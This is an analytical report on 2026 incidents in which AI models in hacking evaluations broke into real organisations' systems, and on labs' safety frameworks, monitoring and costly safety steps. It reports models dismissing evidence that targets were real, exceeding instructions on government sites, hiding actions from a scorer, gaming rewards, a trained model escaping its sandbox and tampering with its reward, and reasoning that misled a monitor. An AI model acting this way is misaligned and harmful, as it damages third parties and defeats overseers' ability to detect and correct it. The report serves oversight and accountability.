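OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that models might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

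All six took place in a test environment run with Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until the July review, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

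Each company could have caught the mistake. Anthropic says it would have helped to check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs live, or read more of them afterwards. It had monitored some risky tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the records.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and sampling is a poor way to find something so rare. A company that reviewed a random tenth of its runs would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and reviewing a random hundredth would lower the chance to about 6%. Monitoring during the test would have been far more useful, since the runs that caused the incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

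The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, because the AI agent used to search for relevant records overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the tests and the incident in August while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

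Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

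In July Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured because its newest model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran the model from points in the same test, it usually continued the attack, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

### How the two failures compare

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular |
|---|---|---|
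| Who was responsible for isolation | OpenAI, on its own systems | Anthropic and Irregular, in an environment Irregular ran |
| Protection in place | A sandbox, limits on network access and general security alerts, but no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Mainly the configuration of the environment, which was wrong |
| Who detected the break-ins | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced them to its own models | Anthropic, in a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
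| From break-in to the company knowing | Nine days | About three months for the earliest case found in July; about seven for the January case |
| From knowing to telling the public | One day | Six days for the first three cases; at least nine days for the fourth |
| Outside review | Six days on site, with the organisational questions excluded | METR agreed to an initial eight weeks, with wider access |

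The harm and the management failure were both worse in OpenAI's case. OpenAI staff had seen agents get out more than once before the company restarted the tests, while nobody at Anthropic is known to have seen the problem and let the tests continue. Anthropic's mistake was more basic, though, since its models did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet.

OpenAI could have assumed that unknown software flaws existed and added a second barrier, especially as it had just learned that agents could take over the software store. Its best defence is that the agents used flaws nobody had known about, which it could not have repaired in advance. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) judged both companies' incidents preventable. Three weeks later, OpenAI published the full history of early warnings, which strengthens their case.

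One outside tester's error affected several companies. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and broken into a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and added that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. An evaluator that serves several companies can spread good practice among them, but a mistake in its set-up can affect them all. Meta also disclosed a similar attack by one of its models, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, and UK AISI reported an incident in its own tests.

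Both companies published quickly once they knew, but their first accounts were incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the break-in but did not mention the 5 July incident or the earlier signs. The public did not learn until 26 August that staff had seen warnings in May. Anthropic's first account missed an incident and presented its models too favourably, though the company corrected both errors itself within six weeks.

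Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the better model for outside review. METR may look at records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. The two can agree to extend the arrangement beyond eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet, so it is too early to tell whether these terms led to a better review.

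### What the companies changed

OpenAI is rebuilding its test environments on the assumption that any single barrier may fail. Risky tests must run in sandboxes with stronger separation from the machines that host them. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox and a separate set surrounds the wider computing cluster, so getting past the first should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work.

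OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when that model uses tools in training or tests. The most serious alerts go to researchers and security staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June. Staff had found the alert to be genuine, so the new rule would have required them to pause the test if the company had classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who must approve restarting it, the decision that mattered most in July. In August it was still drafting those rules and building a tool to halt tests across the whole company.

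Anthropic acknowledged on 31 August that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense". It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and built software that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The software blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

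Blocking actions directly may prove important, because a model's written reasoning can mislead the software that reads it. Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, and they missed the one that worried it most. The model had argued persuasively in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the claim. The live blocking software reliably caught this behaviour. OpenAI's monitors look at actions as well as reasoning and did well on OpenAI's own incident, but Anthropic's result is a reason not to make them the main barrier.

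Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of conditions:

- **Isolation.** Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model itself, and the evaluator confirms this before every test. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
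- **Validation.** Before the real test, the evaluator has the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The evaluator also confirms that each task has a solution.
- **Scope.** The instructions name the permitted targets and actions. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.
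- **Live monitoring.** Software follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the software ends the test and alerts a person.

These conditions address the known failures. A check before each test would have found the open connection at Irregular, and removing impossible tasks would have eliminated much of what led OpenAI's agents to cheat. The wording of the instructions matters because a false statement about the internet gave Anthropic's models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

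Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally and has resumed outside tests under them. But these are only one company's terms of access, so an evaluator that works for several developers may face different rules from each. Enforcement of Anthropic's rules also depends on its willingness to withhold a model from an evaluator whose results it needs. OpenAI promised in August to review its approach to outside testing, including isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

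### Why a failed test is not a stolen model

Neither company has reported that anyone took a model's weights during these incidents. Strong protection of the weights would not by itself have prevented the incidents, because the companies were running the models themselves.

OpenAI's case is relevant to its defences against intruders because its agents had unauthorised internet access for 11 days before the alert on 19 July. That same day, they gained full administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. RAND's SL3 requires a company to assume that an attacker may already be inside. The agents tried to cover their tracks from the test's automatic scorer but made little effort to hide from human staff. A spy with the same access would have been more careful and probably harder to notice.

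The incident doesn't prove that a spy could have taken the weights. OpenAI has not said whether the agents could have reached any weights from that cluster, and copying a very large file past limits on outgoing data is a different task from breaking into a server. OpenAI said after the incident that it was tightening access to its weights, which suggests it saw room for improvement, though it is unclear how much.

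The Anthropic incidents provide even less evidence about theft. The tests ran on separate machines with no access to the company's sensitive internal systems, and the models reached the internet through a connection that was already open. Anthropic says its internal security played no part, and the known facts support that. The incidents do support RAND's warning about suppliers, because the weak point was at a firm that Anthropic had chosen to trust. The same was true in April, when outsiders gained access to Mythos through a contractor.

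## Do the companies keep their safety and security promises?

After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic promised stricter rules for their tests. They had made many promises before. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the protections the company will then add. Anthropic's record is the best documented. It has mostly kept its promises to publish and to accept outside review, but it rewrote its most demanding promises, on stopping work and on keeping out foreign intelligence services, before it had to keep them.

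### How a safety framework works

A safety framework needs four parts to limit what a company does. A threshold describes an ability that calls for more protection, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. A test shows whether a model has that ability. The framework must also include a required protection and a consequence if that protection is not ready, such as holding back the model, because a framework without a consequence only states the company's intentions.

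Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, and in May OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model gives such people meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (a "High" capability) |
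| Test | No fixed test; Anthropic sets out its evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests, then closer study where needed; an internal advisory group reviews the results |
| Protection | At least the safeguards Anthropic calls ASL-3, including filters on dangerous questions and answers, access controls and security measures | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and stronger security |
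| If the protection is missing | No automatic stop; the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and Anthropic reports noteworthy lapses | OpenAI does not release the model |

On paper, OpenAI's rule is stricter because it requires a model to be protected before release. At a higher threshold, called Critical, it also requires protection during development. But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise much.

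Anthropic has already had a lapse under its weapons threshold. In August 2026 it disclosed a gap in its filters that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report. Anthropic raised its estimate of the weapons risk but still called it low. The company did keep its promise to report such lapses, and outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic published it.

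### What Anthropic and OpenAI loosened and tightened

Anthropic's largest retreat was from its promise to protect model weights from theft by states. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required at least ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic described ASL-4 as protection against theft of the weights by state-level attackers. If the company could not put required safeguards in place, it would use interim measures, and if those fell short, harsher ones such as withdrawing the model or pausing training.

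Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that requirement with a recommendation that all developers at this threshold have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic writes of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It plans ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but it could complete these without improving its own security, and the policy sets no date by which it must reach SL4.

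Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build protections while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

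This argument applies more strongly to pausing than to security. A pause by one company achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month. Better security protects a company's own model weights whatever its rivals do, though it helps less if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere. Better security also slows research, which is why Aschenbrenner expected companies to avoid it unless their rivals adopted it too.

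Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, objected that Anthropic had broken its word. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day as the new policy, takes the opposite view. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

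Anthropic had warned that it might do this, so it did not break the letter of its policy. But it acted before the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while others continue without strong protections, had arisen, as Anthropic itself wrote. The old policy therefore could not be relied on as a promise to accept a commercial loss, since Anthropic reconsidered it before suffering one.

Smaller revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Anthropic records them in a changelog, which makes its weakened commitments easier to trace than those of companies that keep no changelog.

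| Date | Loosened | Tightened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Removed distillation from the attacks its basic security standard had to stop; replaced tests fixed in advance with a general case that a model is far from a threshold; doubled the time between full assessments to six months | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Added a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
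| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the attackers ASL-3 security had to stop | |
| February 2026 | Turned state-level security and the pause into recommendations or conditional promises | Required regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| April 2026 | | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, request outside reviews, and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers |
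| July 2026 | Guaranteed fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Required public disclosure of every redaction |

Anthropic justified the May 2025 change by arguing that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the change still narrowed the standard eight days before Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect and had to meet it. The 2024 change on distillation also looks worse in hindsight. Anthropic reasoned that the models concerned were not yet dangerous, but two years later US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

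Most of the commitments Anthropic tightened concern disclosure and review, while its larger concessions are on the actions it must take. Disclosure puts some pressure on the company because employees, customers and legislators can act on a bad report, though none of them has to.

OpenAI loosened its rules too. Before April 2025, it had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. It now releases models with High capabilities if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The old rule also measured risk after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds. OpenAI also stopped tracking mass persuasion under the framework, leaving that risk to its other policies. OpenAI argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved, and that the new text set stronger requirements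 for them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, describes the new version as clearer than the old one and approves of its attention to models that misbehave while in use inside the company. But it found almost nothing in the framework on how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, which leaves the company free to release a model on weak evidence without breaking its own rule.

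### What the scorecards measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

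Companies scored lowest on the parts that would restrain them most. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most kept discretion over important steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

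The researchers scored only what companies had written, so a company could score well without following its own policy. They also checked whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was. The study predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which would probably lose marks for vaguer commitments and gain some for reporting and review.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct. They used public disclosures to score sixteen companies' behaviour against eight commitments the companies had made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the commitment to protect unreleased model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

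A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company might protect its weights well but not publish how, since the details could help a thief. The score is therefore only weak evidence of poor security, though it strongly suggests that the public cannot check whether most companies kept this promise.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, uses broader criteria in its AI Safety Index. It grades companies on dozens of indicators in six areas, including practices that no framework mentions. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. The broader criteria bring the grade closer to measuring what companies do, but it also combines published policies, test results and the panel's judgement, so readers cannot tell from the grade which promise a company broke.

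Compliance with the newest joint promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, would be hard to judge. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory could therefore skip an outside test and say that it was not appropriate.

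### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

The day after the Paris Call, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help even more, every other kind of dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

A company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other, which Anthropic says it has met, is to observe or expect AI abilities improving at twice the normal pace. Suppose more computing power and better methods each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, or ninefold together. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and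 the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it clarified that a steady overall pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and said the threshold had been difficult to define.

#### METR's reviews

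METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on how much its models helped them, but METR thought the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions made the answers nearly worthless as evidence about overall risk. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

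In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that an overall speedup of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

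The phrase "less than two" was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close Anthropic was to its own threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. They thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

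METR published its own estimate the same day. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Since October 2025, the main measure, a combined benchmark score, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

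Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also relied on other evidence, but readers cannot weigh it because Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

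Doubling the pace of progress may require researchers inside the company to work much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. Progress comes from computing power and better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total pace. Finding new methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up must be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find, and noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. Cotra acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Cotra also thought,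 on the public evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

#### What the policy then required

Anthropic announced the decision on 10 November in a filing for its stock-market listing. It said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A week earlier it had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It deserves some credit for acting on a forecast, since benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. But it redacted the forecasts, so outsiders cannot check the basis of the decision.

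Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, it plans to:

- carry out the ambitious security research projects;
- keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
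- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

The policy contains two promises to delay development. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Both promises depend on knowing a lot about competitors, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply. Because several companies are close together at the frontier, neither condition is likely to be met soon.

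Outside review is Anthropic's firmest remaining commitment. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy. The reviewer may then publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. These terms are better than some METR has worked under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

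Anthropic could use the wording to postpone even this. The duty applies to reports on models that have crossed the threshold, but Anthropic met the threshold on the basis of models it has not yet built. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It could therefore argue that no existing model triggers the review. That argument would be hard to defend after the announcement, and Anthropic has not made it publicly.

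Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). The August report came out in the middle of the month, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. It should show how much of the promised work Anthropic has done and whether it accepts the full outside review.

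The May 2025 policy could have required much more of Anthropic. It also set the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, but measured that against the average from 2018 to 2024, so Anthropic might not have judged the threshold met in November 2026. If it had, it would have needed security against state-level theft, which no frontier company is known to have.

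## Has safety work cost the companies anything?

Anthropic did not have to stop any work when it met its threshold in November. But both Anthropic and OpenAI had already stopped, slowed or withheld something at other points in 2026. Those decisions are better evidence than any policy is of whether safety work is mostly for show. When a company gives up time, money or a product for safety, its safety work is restraining it at least that much.

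Some costly safety steps also benefit the company. Stronger security protects its property. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so fixing it is partly quality control. A company that holds a model back as too dangerous also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. These steps may be sincere, but a company that cared nothing for safety might have taken them too.

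The timing of a pause can help show why a company made it. A company that pauses after a public failure may be trying to repair its reputation. That explanation is weaker if nobody outside the company knew of a problem. Outside confirmation also matters, since a company chooses which of its sacrifices to describe.

| Step in 2026 | What the company gave up | Did a public failure come first? | Can outsiders confirm it? |
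|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid part of a training run (February) | Three days of training | No | No |
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms (February) | Sales to US federal agencies | No | Yes, the dispute was public |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks (April) | About a month of changes | None that it mentions | No |
| Anthropic moved staff to security (from April) | The work of about 150 product engineers, and most new features | None that it mentions | No |
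| Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release (April) | General sales of the model | No | Yes |
| Anthropic paused hacking tests and riskier training (from July) | Several weeks of some training | Yes | No |
| OpenAI paused training (July and August) | Two weeks of one kind of training, and longer for its largest run | Yes | No |
| OpenAI paused training again (late September) | Unknown | Yes | No |
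| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | A launch on the eve of its developer conference | Yes, but not one involving this model | Yes |

### What Anthropic gave up before July

In February Anthropic was training Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before these habits appeared, and changed the tasks that had produced them.

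The April freeze dealt with the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic was producing training environments, the tasks and simulated workplaces in which a model practises, faster than its systems could check them. It had also found that some runs were accidentally rewarding or penalising the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is doing. Nobody could change the environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system behind them. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and put those back only after fixing them. Anthropic describes a freeze on changes, not a halt to training, so it probably lost a month of improvements and a good deal of staff time.

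Both steps made the models better products. An experiment by Anthropic suggests that they also mattered for safety. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several models on public sale did anything as bad. But the experiment compares Anthropic's models with one deliberately trained on faulty environments, so it cannot show how many such environments the company still uses. Anthropic acknowledges that some got past its checks, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

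Of these measures, the security campaign took the most staff time. Besides the 150 product engineers, Anthropic moved some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If the engineers stayed for two to three months, until early summer, their work adds up to between 25 and 38 person-years. Even with no interest in public safety, Anthropic would have had reason to do some of this work, because theft of the weights would hurt the company first, but it would have had less reason to delay its own products.

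Withholding Mythos is weaker evidence than it looks that safety work cost Anthropic anything. The company gave up general sales of the model, though nobody outside can say how much they would have brought in. It also got worldwide attention for having a model that was too good at hacking to sell. By August, selected partners could use Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking, while ordinary customers could buy models such as Claude Fable 5 that had them. The restriction may well be the right policy, but a company could also adopt it for commercial reasons.

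Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by commercial motives. At the time, Anthropic was the only AI developer whose models the US military could use on its classified systems, according to the law firm Cravath's newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out domestic surveillance and the operation of fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence secretary said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label previously meant for firms suspected of working with foreign adversaries.

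Anthropic may have won some goodwill from customers and staff, but it publicly lost a valuable position. The case shows that the company will accept a loss over a principle, but not that a bad test result can stop a release, because the dispute was over what a customer could do with a model Anthropic was already selling.

Anthropic published its account of its February and April decisions on 31 August, a month after it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems. It had every reason to show that it had been careful all along. Some of what it disclosed was unflattering, such as the accidental training on written reasoning, which makes the account more believable. But no outsider has confirmed the costs, and press coverage does not help much. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), for example, took its information about the July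 pauses from the same company post.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The company quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack, but it had never planned to release that model, so it lost no product. For two weeks, or about 4% of a year, it also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", and Fortune reported that work on products for customers continued.

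The longer delay was probably more expensive. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested the new protections on smaller runs. OpenAI wrote that the work had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

Embarrassment was one reason OpenAI slowed its frontier training. Another was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That threshold applies even during development, so the framework may have slowed the company down, which critics doubt such documents can do. But OpenAI gave both reasons together, after the break-in, so we can't tell whether the framework alone would have been enough.

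OpenAI announced the second pause in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had overstepped their instructions on federal websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose private information. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future.

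Three days after that disclosure, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The delay came a day before Sam Altman, the chief executive, was due to open the company's annual developer conference.

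This delay is the best evidence that a safety finding can restrain OpenAI. The company found a fault in a model that was ready to sell and postponed the launch, even though it would have wanted something new to show at the time. The fault was also closely tied to a selling point, since customers want an agent that keeps going.

The circumstances made the decision to delay easier, though. OpenAI had just warned federal agencies about agents that exceeded their instructions, and its president was expected at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. Launching another model with the same tendency that week could have hurt OpenAI more than waiting. A delay without those pressures, and with a rival about to launch, would be a harder test of the company's willingness to wait.

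### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies appears to have publicly described a comparable pause, rollback or withheld release in 2026, though there may have been some. Outsiders know about Anthropic's three lost days only because Anthropic chose to write about them, and another company might take a similar step without disclosing it.

Still, a company that wants credit for restraint has to give outsiders enough information to judge it. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so, partly because their failures forced them to explain themselves. The other three have not, so the claim that their safety work is mostly for show remains untested.

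### The people who left and the people who stayed

For more than two years, departing staff have accused OpenAI of putting products first. Jan Leike, who co-led its Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his departure. OpenAI had set up the team in 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power.

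A fifth of a leading company's computing power would have been a very large cost. But Leike said his team had been struggling to get enough of it, according to *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team the month he left. It later closed two more teams that did related work, in October 2024 and February 2026, according to The Next Web.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, left as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. The safety teams now report to a vice president who answers to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. The argument for the merger was that it would give safety staff a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The worry is that the executives responsible for producing models now manage the people who might delay them. The Astra decision came two months later, so the new structure does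 not always prevent a delay.

#### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of caring more about beating each other than about acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held a stake in OpenAI.

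Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. If talk of extinction were a sales technique, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there, agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, as quoted in The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. He said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter that Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models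 low-risk.

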